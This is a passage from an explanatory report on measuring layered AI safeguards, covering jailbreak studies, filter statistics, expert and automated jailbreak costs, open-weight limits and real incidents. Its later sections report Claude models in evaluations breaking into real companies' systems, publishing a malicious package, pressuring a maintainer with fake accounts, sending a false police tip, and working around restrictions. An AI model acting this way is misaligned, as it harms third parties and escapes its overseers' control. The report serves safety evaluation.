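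The researchers also tested every safeguard on the same 800 attack prompts. On Vicuna, the guard model blocked 786 of them, the deeper probe 30 and the token check 7. The text filter and the other probe had a φ of 1, the value for completely correlated failure, only because neither blocked any prompts.

Block counts were also a poor guide to how much harm each layer prevented. On Llama, the deeper probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts but barely changed the number of harmful answers, because nearly all the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. The token check blocked only 295 but prevented more harmful answers, because many of those prompts would have worked.

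### Attacking the whole stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked several safeguards at once. They predicted the result from the share of requests that had got past every layer in separate tests, and compared this prediction with the actual result. The unprotected Vicuna had a break rate of 74%.

| Layers around Vicuna | Best single layer | Prediction | Measured together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
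| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Six, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Both probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Token check and aggregator | 65% | 59% | 66% |

Together, the six weaker layers cut the break rate from 74% to 57%, and the best of them alone achieved about half of that reduction. If the six layers had been independent, their combined break rate would have been 14%, the product of their individual rates. None of the pairs did better than its stronger member alone. In the full stack, the guard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

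Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between the layers, but chance may explain much of it. An attack that succeeds in one run can fail in the next, so the prediction would be too low even if the layers did nothing. For example, if two runs on the unprotected model each had a break rate of 74%, with a φ of 0.62, the formula would predict that both succeed on only 67% of requests, the same as its prediction for the two probes. Either way, a developer needs to test attacks against the whole stack to know how well it works.

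The guard model's result also depended on the attack. When the researchers switched to a different kind of automated attack, with about a thirtieth as many attempts, the guard model's break rate rose from 3% to 19%. The same attack succeeded only 22% of the time against Vicuna with no safeguard, so the guard model, which had seemed almost sufficient on its own, now made little difference. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues in which a layered test pipeline that had stopped standard attacks also failed against attackers who planned for its layers.

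The stack also refused so many harmless requests that it was nearly unusable. Vicuna by itself refused 8 of 100 harmless requests. When the layers were tested separately, at least one layer refused 60 of them. The assembled stack refused 83, including 23 that no layer had refused alone. It answered two of another 400 harmless requests.

These are small, old models, and nobody had tuned the seven safeguards to work as a product, so the percentages are weak evidence about Claude or ChatGPT. The study also covers only single-message attacks. A more basic limit is that φ becomes meaningless for a safeguard that almost never fails, so researchers can measure correlated failure much better among weak safeguards than among the strong ones that developers most want to know about.

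### Adding one layer at a time in commercial systems

Developers rarely publish results with individual layers switched on and off. OpenAI has published something close to this for its image generators, which suit such tests because filters can check the prompt and the finished image separately.

In an addendum to GPT-4o's system card, OpenAI (2025) reported testing the model's image generator on thousands of conversations from human red-teamers. With only the filters on requests and images, 4.5% of the outputs broke OpenAI's policies. Letting the chat model refuse requests as well reduced that to 2.9%, so refusal stopped about 36% of the violations that the filters had missed. It also raised the share of acceptable requests that the system turned down from 5.9% to 14.4%. The red-teamers' acceptable requests were probably closer to breaking the policies than ordinary ones, but this was still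 a large increase in wrongful refusals for the violations prevented.

Anthropic added its layers in the opposite order and gained much more. The answer filter caught three-quarters of the prompts from the company's first public contest that had got past trained refusal and the request filter.

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) provides enough data to calculate φ for two commercial filters. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images, had a grader pick out the images that broke OpenAI's policies, and checked whether each filter would have caught them. It tested both the generator's instant mode and its thinking mode, in which the model reasons first and can turn a harmful request into a safe one.

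| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Request filter's misses | 156 | 242 |
| Image filter's misses | 87 | 107 |
| Misses by both | 27 | 58 |
| Misses by both, if independent | 20 | 56 |
| Final rate of forbidden images | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The two filters fail almost independently, with a φ of about 0.08 in instant mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. One would hope for this from layers that check different evidence, since an innocent-sounding prompt can still produce an obviously forbidden image.

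These figures have two limitations. First, OpenAI designed the prompts to be difficult, but the card does not describe attackers who adapted to the filters by learning from each block. Second, a model did the grading. If it tends to overlook the same kind of image as the image filter, which is also a reasoning model, the table omits some of the filter's misses.

Trained behaviour and filters overlapped far more than the filters did with each other. Thinking mode produced forbidden images less than a third as often as instant mode, but the rate after filtering was almost the same. The filters missed 3.9% of forbidden images in instant mode and 12.5% in thinking mode. Had they missed only 3.9% in thinking mode too, its final rate would have been about 0.26%. It seems that the model's training mostly removed images the filters would have caught anyway, and left the ones that were harder to catch.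 The comparison is imperfect because thinking mode can also search the web and make several images from one prompt. But the result fits the earlier example of plain and disguised requests, in which both layers do well on the same easy cases.

A later card, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, reports the outcomes by topic. The figures below are for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, again on prompts written to produce forbidden images.

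| Topic | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown | Share of unsafe cases that the filters stopped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 95% |
| Sexual content | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 99% |
| Politics | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 96% |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 78% |

Without the filters, the model would apparently have produced a forbidden image for most of the sexual prompts, but the filters caught nearly all of them, so this topic had one of the lowest final rates of forbidden images. The model safely handled most prompts asking for help with wrongdoing, but the filters missed more than a fifth of the rest, and this topic had the highest final rate. It is presumably harder to tell whether an image helps someone commit a crime than whether it is sexual.

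OpenAI counts every blocked request as an unsafe generation, although the model might have turned some of them into safe images, so the table may understate how safe the model is without filters. The overall rate of unsafe images was lower than Images 2.0's 1.64% on the same test, but the difference was not statistically significant. Neither of the two newer cards gives an over-refusal rate, the most discouraging figure in the 2025 results.

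### How long an expert needs

Percentages like these describe a fixed set of prompts. The UK's AI Security Institute instead measures how long its experts need to get past all of a company's layers. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two leading systems released six months apart. On the earlier one, an expert needed 10 minutes to find and use a publicly known universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse. The later one took over 7 hours and required a new jailbreak.

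AISI had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested by then. The answers it obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards. The added layers had made misuse slower and more demanding, but had not prevented it. The delay is still very useful. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff, and an attacker who works for seven hours leaves much more activity for monitoring to detect than one who finishes in ten minutes.

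The fortyfold increase is based on only two systems, in one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI credits several additions by developers: safety training such as deliberative alignment, real-time filters such as Anthropic's, and more effort to find and repair jailbreaks. It did not test these separately, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

Protection varied widely outside that comparison.

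- **Topic:** Jailbreaks were often much easier to find for requests that had nothing to do with biology. Some filters cover only one kind of misuse, and subjects with few innocent uses are easier to block. Even within a category, some models answered certain malicious requests with no jailbreak at all.
- **Developer:** Some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists many hours. AISI puts this down mainly to how much effort a company invests in its defences and which of its systems get them.
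- **Access:** Open-weight models were quick to break, and AISI warns that services which let customers fine-tune a model, or use it without some of the filters, may also be weaker.

More capable models were not reliably safer in a public competition, where differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks.

AISI had not listed a second edition of the trends report by November 2026, but in February it announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, the cost of that search will become a better measure of safety than hours of expert time.

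FAR.AI measured that cost in July 2026, using the same automated attacks on four systems. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, an attack that worked on Grok 4.5 in every subject tested cost $58 to find, and one for hacking alone cost $24. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. The gap AISI described between developers therefore remained. FAR.AI also thinks the gap comes from differences in investment, because every weakness it found has a known defence that another company already uses.

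The two clean results are consistent with AISI's record of breaking everything it tested. FAR.AI assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and it withheld some of its attacks. For some models, a skilled attacker found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The $14,000 is the estimated cost of finding a jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools, and someone with a better idea might spend much less.

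All of these tests concern people who want harmful answers. To catch agents that act without permission, developers rely more on monitors that read the agents' actions and reasoning. This layer may be weakening, as AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch such behaviour are fading in the models AISI tests before release.

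### What remains in an open-weight model

The calculations so far assume that every layer stays in place. Once people can download a model, most of the layers become optional.

| Layer | After someone downloads the model |
| --- | --- |
| Removal of dangerous training data | Still works, but further training may restore the knowledge |
| Trained refusal | Works until the user removes it, which is cheap |
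| Filters | The user can leave them out |
| Monitoring and account closure | The developer sees no conversations and has no account to close |
| Repairs after release | Do not reach copies that people already have |

In the example at the start of this section, two layers that each missed 10% of harmful cases let 3.7% through together. If one layer is trained refusal and the other is a filter, someone who runs the model without the filter gets harmful answers in 10% of those cases, and someone who also removes the refusals gets them in nearly all. A company that offers an open-weight model as a service can add its own filters and monitoring, but these only affect people who choose to use that service.

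Of the layers, removing dangerous material from the training data holds up best after a user downloads the model, because the model never learned the material and the user has no safeguard to switch off. In October 2026, AISI reported that this method removed dangerous abilities from open-weight protein models and mostly spared their other abilities, but did not necessarily withstand fine-tuning. Protein models are specialised, and the result may not carry over to chatbots, which learn from a far wider range of text.

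Open-weight models also limit what safeguards on other models can achieve. In an evaluation of hacking ability published in July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two recent open-weight models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Even if a closed model's safeguards hold perfectly, a determined user can wait for an open-weight model with the same abilities and remove its refusals. AISI's trends report calls this delay an "adaptation buffer", in which defenders can repair software and governments can prepare.

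## Evidence from real use

In real use, users rather than testers choose the requests sent to a model. To learn whether a safeguard reduces harm among these users, a developer has to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Comparisons that could show an effect

Random assignment gives the most trustworthy estimate of a safeguard's effect. A developer with a new filter can switch it on for a randomly chosen half of its accounts, keep the old one for the rest, and count harmful answers in both groups. It should randomise accounts rather than conversations, because otherwise a blocked user could open a new conversation and try again under the old filter. Developers often release updates in stages anyway, so choosing at random who gets an update first adds little work. It would be indefensible, though, to leave half of all users without protection against weapons requests.

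Rare harms require very large groups. Let p₁ be the share of accounts that receive a harmful answer under the old filter and p₂ the share under the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many accounts:

7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

To detect that a new filter halves a rate of 1 in 10,000, a trial needs about 470,000 accounts per group. If the rate is 1 in a million, it needs 47 million per group, which only the largest services could manage.

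Without random assignment, a developer can compare the rate of harmful answers before and after a change. The comparison is fair only if graders judge both samples by the same rules and the traffic stays comparable. If a popular film about suicide comes out in the same week as an update, many more people may raise the subject, and their questions may be easier or harder than usual.

When one product changes suddenly, similar products that stayed the same can serve as a comparison. Suppose harmful images fall from 200 to 80 per million requests in the product that changed, and from 200 to 150 in the others. The estimated effect is (80 − 200) − (150 − 200), or −70 per million, because a fall of 50 would probably have happened anyway. This assumes that without the change, the rate would have fallen by the same amount in all the products. The estimate overstates the safeguard's effect if blocked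 users move to the other products and increase the harm there.

These comparisons count harmful answers. Measuring any resulting harm would require records from outside the company, such as fraud losses or hospital admissions. None of the evidence below comes from randomized experiments, and very little of it measures harm directly.

### Conversations about suicide and mental illness

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental-health crisis and how much an update to GPT-5 had improved the answers they get. It estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

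OpenAI assessed the update on real traffic and on two sets of deliberately difficult conversations. Clinicians graded one set and an automated grader scored the other.

| Subject | Share of weekly users | Cut in undesired answers, real traffic | Cut compared with GPT-4o, graded by clinicians | Undesired answers, automated test (earlier GPT-5 → update) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 65% | 39% | 73% → 8% |
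| Suicide or self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 52% | 23% → 9% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | 80% | 42% | 50% → 3% |

The real-traffic column is the closest thing to a before-and-after rate in these cases, but OpenAI gave only the relative change. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. If each of the 1.2 million people got one relevant answer a week, 42,000 of them would still get a bad answer at the 3.5% rate, and 4,200 at the 0.35% rate.

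OpenAI also defined what counts as an undesired answer, trained the model to avoid such answers, and then used the same definition to measure the result. This is a sensible way to check whether the training worked, but it can't show that the definition is right. The clinicians agreed with one another on only 71–77% of the answers they graded. Nobody measured what the users did afterward.

Two weeks earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, had reported far worse results. It sent 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use to both GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and judged 53% of GPT-5's answers harmful, compared with 43% of GPT-4o's. With so few prompts, chance could explain the gap between the two models, but not the high rates for both. OpenAI replied that the Center had used the API, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and had tested GPT-5 before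 the early October improvements. The Center's results are therefore not evidence against the update. The Guardian tried a few prompts on the updated model, which sometimes gave a user who hinted at suicide both a crisis line and the practical details they had asked for.

A developer and an outside tester can measure very different failure rates for the same model without either making a mistake. Suppose a model fails in half of the hardest 1% of sensitive conversations and in 0.5% of the rest. Its failure rate across all real sensitive conversations is about 1%, but a tester who writes only hard prompts will measure 50%. The two may also define failure differently. A campaign group may count any detail that could be misused as a failure, while a clinician may accept some of those details as harm reduction. Outside tests may also miss failures that occur in long conversations, because a tester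 with a new account can't easily reproduce months of conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer.

### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by xAI, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate randomly sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok produced over the 11 days to January 8, 2026. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. The New York Times counted at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women out of 4.4 million images over nine days.

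Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. The Center included people in swimwear or underwear, and because it did not look at the prompts, its total mixes edited photographs of real people with images of invented people. Its estimate for children is based on only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move it by a fifth in either direction. There is still little doubt about the order of magnitude.

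On January 9, X limited image generation through Grok's public replies to paying subscribers. On January 14, it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including subscribers, and that X would block such images where they are illegal.

This was a good opportunity to measure a safeguard because one product changed on known dates while its competitors did not. The Times reported that Grok's output fell sharply after the first restriction. Some of that fall would have happened anyway because the craze was so recent. Grok had posted only about 312,000 images in the nine days before the craze took off. A paywall also reduces harmless and harmful images alike. Testing whether the second restriction worked would have required repeating the Center's sampling after January 14 to see whether the sexualised share had dropped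 from about 65%.

Reuters reporters gave the Grok chatbot photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked for sexualised versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in the days after the January 14 announcement and with 29 of 43 (67%) at the end of the month, a decline small enough to be chance. Reuters also noted that Grok's public account was no longer producing images on the earlier scale. The restrictions therefore seem to have reduced the images strangers saw on X far more than those a user could obtain in private. The reduction in public images is a real gain for the people pictured, since public posting was part of the abuse, but a filter that lets through two thirds of such requests is weak.

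### Warnings without prevention

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that the chatbot encouraged him, that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that no one intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he broke its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

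If the counts are right, detection worked and the failure came afterward. A classifier that misses few cases protects users only once the developer has decided who gets its alerts. OpenAI said at the time that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Having people review every case would have required 2,400 reviewers, assuming 1.2 million users a week and 100 cases per reviewer a day, five days a week. A developer can automate lighter responses, such as the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025, which can alert a parent when a teenager seems to be in acute distress.

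On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. Months earlier, a person had reviewed the attacker's ChatGPT account for OpenAI. The company has confirmed that it identified the account in June 2025 for violent content, closed it, and considered telling the police. It decided that the case did not meet its standard of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others. The Wall Street Journal reported, based on its sources, that about a dozen employees had discussed the account and that some of them wanted to call the police.

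After the shooting, OpenAI found that the attacker had opened a second account. It loosened its standard for referrals and said it would have reported the first account under the new standard. It is unknown whether a report in June would have prevented the attack eight months later. The police had already been to the family's home over mental-health concerns and had removed guns, which they later returned.

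Lowering the standard for police referrals, like lowering a filter's threshold, catches more real threats but also produces more false positives. Here, a false positive can mean a police visit to someone who was writing a violent story. OpenAI could estimate how many referrals are false positives by recording how the police classify the cases it refers.

These two cases can't show how often flags help, because lawsuits and news reports cover the conversations that ended badly and miss people who called a crisis line at ChatGPT's suggestion. They are more useful for locating the step that failed. In both cases, that seems to have been the decision after the flag, which a more sensitive classifier would not fix.

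### Misuse campaigns

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding tool, Claude Code, to break into other organisations. In a report that November, it attributed the campaign to the Chinese state with high confidence. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them, and Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. Over ten days, Anthropic closed the group's accounts as it found them, warned the victims and informed the authorities.

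Monitoring ended the group's use of those accounts, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. The earlier safeguards failed because the attackers had presented their work as legitimate security testing. Anthropic's report doesn't establish how many of the 30 targets the group would have breached without intervention, or whether the group continued with another model.

Attackers kept using the method after the accounts were closed. In its threat report of September 2026, Anthropic says the method it described in November has since spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Publicly available tools now reproduce much of it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, Anthropic banned the accounts in every case in the report, but several of the groups had already done a great deal of damage.

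- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It took mail from at least eight, and copied more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.
- Criminals whom Anthropic suspects of belonging to the ShinyHunters collective took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records.
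- Another affiliate of the same collective broke into one software company and used it to extract data from about 200 of that company's customers.

These operations can finish before a slow safeguard acts. In one breach, the attackers went from first access to bulk theft within hours. In another, they went from a single stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A system that groups flags every night, as one of Anthropic's does, would usually find such a theft after it was over. Each of these groups had many victims, so the system could still protect the next one.

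Closing accounts works less well when attackers use somebody else's account. The criminals stole AI access keys from some of their targets' software suppliers and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks on new customers would not have helped, because the real customer had presumably passed them.

These cases are evidence that monitoring finds serious misuse, but they are poor evidence of how much harm it prevents, because Anthropic chose them and has no comparison group. Victims and security firms could supply one, since they also observe these operations. Microsoft, for example, published its own report in July 2026 on one of the methods the Russian-linked group used. If victims and security firms recorded attacks by date, they could check whether a group's attacks slowed after Anthropic closed the group's accounts, and whether attacks by similar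 groups that used other tools slowed at the same time.

### Agents on real systems

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on July 21, 2026, Anthropic began checking its own hacking evaluations for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found within two days of starting, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. A fourth came to light in August. In all four, the task was to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

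| Model | What it did | What happened outside the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Attacked a real target after it was unable to abort its task | It broke into third parties' systems |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one | It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data |
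| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | It stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The evaluation was meant to measure what the models could do, so they ran without the filters and misuse monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products. The only barriers were the models' normal safety training and their isolation. Once the isolation failed, training alone did not prevent the break-ins. The two companies that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

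Anthropic's searches show how much a count of incidents depends on which records are searched. The July search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic used an AI agent to find those runs, but the search missed a set of them. Staff discovered the gap while gathering records for METR, an independent evaluator, and the fourth incident was in the missing set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

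That is fairly reassuring, though less so than the size of the search suggests. A search that misses half of all incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four known ones, and a reviewer built on Claude may misread a situation in the same way Claude did.

The number of runs is also a poor denominator. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but that low rate probably reflects how rarely a model in Anthropic's runs had both an open internet connection and a reason to use it. AISI's hacking exercise of July 2026, which allowed internet access, is a better guide to what one model did when it had both. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer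 into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

To estimate the effect of the missing safeguards, Anthropic ran them on records of the three main incidents. The hacking filter from Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. The classifier that guards Claude Code when it works without step-by-step approval would have blocked two. New monitors that can stop an action as it happens caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation and the monitor treated that description as accurate.

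Replaying a safeguard on a recorded run is a useful comparison because everything else stays the same up to the first block, but it can't show what the agent would have done next. This is a serious limitation because agents often look for another way. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes milder cases in which Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or got around a fee or an access token to reach data. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. An agent blocked by a filter may therefore try a route that the filter doesn't recognise.

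In the best-known October case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was practising tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a Philadelphia police site an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. The model sent the tip on July 18, and Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators.

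Safeguards run by organizations other than Anthropic limited the damage in more than one of these cases. The site's spam filter caught the false tip, and PyPI, the public library that hosted the malicious package, removed it automatically after about an hour. Less well-defended sites would not offer the same protection against an agent's actions.

Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave a test environment as they happen and alerts a person (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). After the October cases, the company also cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Incidents in evaluations should now become rarer, but because the connection is cut, a decline will be little evidence that the models or the monitors have improved.

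Anthropic made a better comparison for training by rebuilding the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation and running several models through it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. All three had the same task, so the newer models probably are less prone to such actions, and Anthropic found some evidence that additional alignment training contributed. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. On the real internet, they could act harmfully less often, or they could wrongly conclude that it was simulated, as Mythos 5 did.

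### Where blocked users go

A blocked user may give up or get the same answer from another tool. If a safeguard blocks 10,000 harmful answers and users get 70% of them from other tools, it prevents 3,000. The developer can count the blocked answers but cannot directly observe what share of them users get elsewhere.

Images of child sexual abuse give some idea of how large d can be. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making such material with AI. The people who make it evidently have a source that commercial filters and account bans cannot block. This is consistent with safeguards on commercial products having pushed them to open-weight models, but does not prove it. Many may have started with open-weight models, which are free, private and easy to adapt. To measure displacement, researchers would need to check whether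 use of the modified models rose soon after a commercial product tightened its rules.

Grok is evidence in the other direction. Modified open-weight models that could produce sexualised images of real people had existed for years before December 2025, yet after a new feature appeared on X, Grok's output rose about fourteenfold in nine days, and a large part of it was sexualised. Most of the people making these images had apparently been unwilling to install a model and learn to run it, or had not thought of making them until they saw others do it. For people like them, d is probably low, and even a crude restriction on a popular product prevents a lot of harm. Part of the appeal was also posting the image under the victim's own photograph, which a private tool doesn't offer.

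Users can also switch between models from the same company. The stricter filters on Fable and Mythos models may explain why the hackers in Anthropic's September report did not use them, but the hackers may have settled for a weaker model with looser filters. If so, the stricter filters served part of their purpose by keeping the stronger models' abilities from the hackers, but they did not prevent the victims in the report from losing their data.
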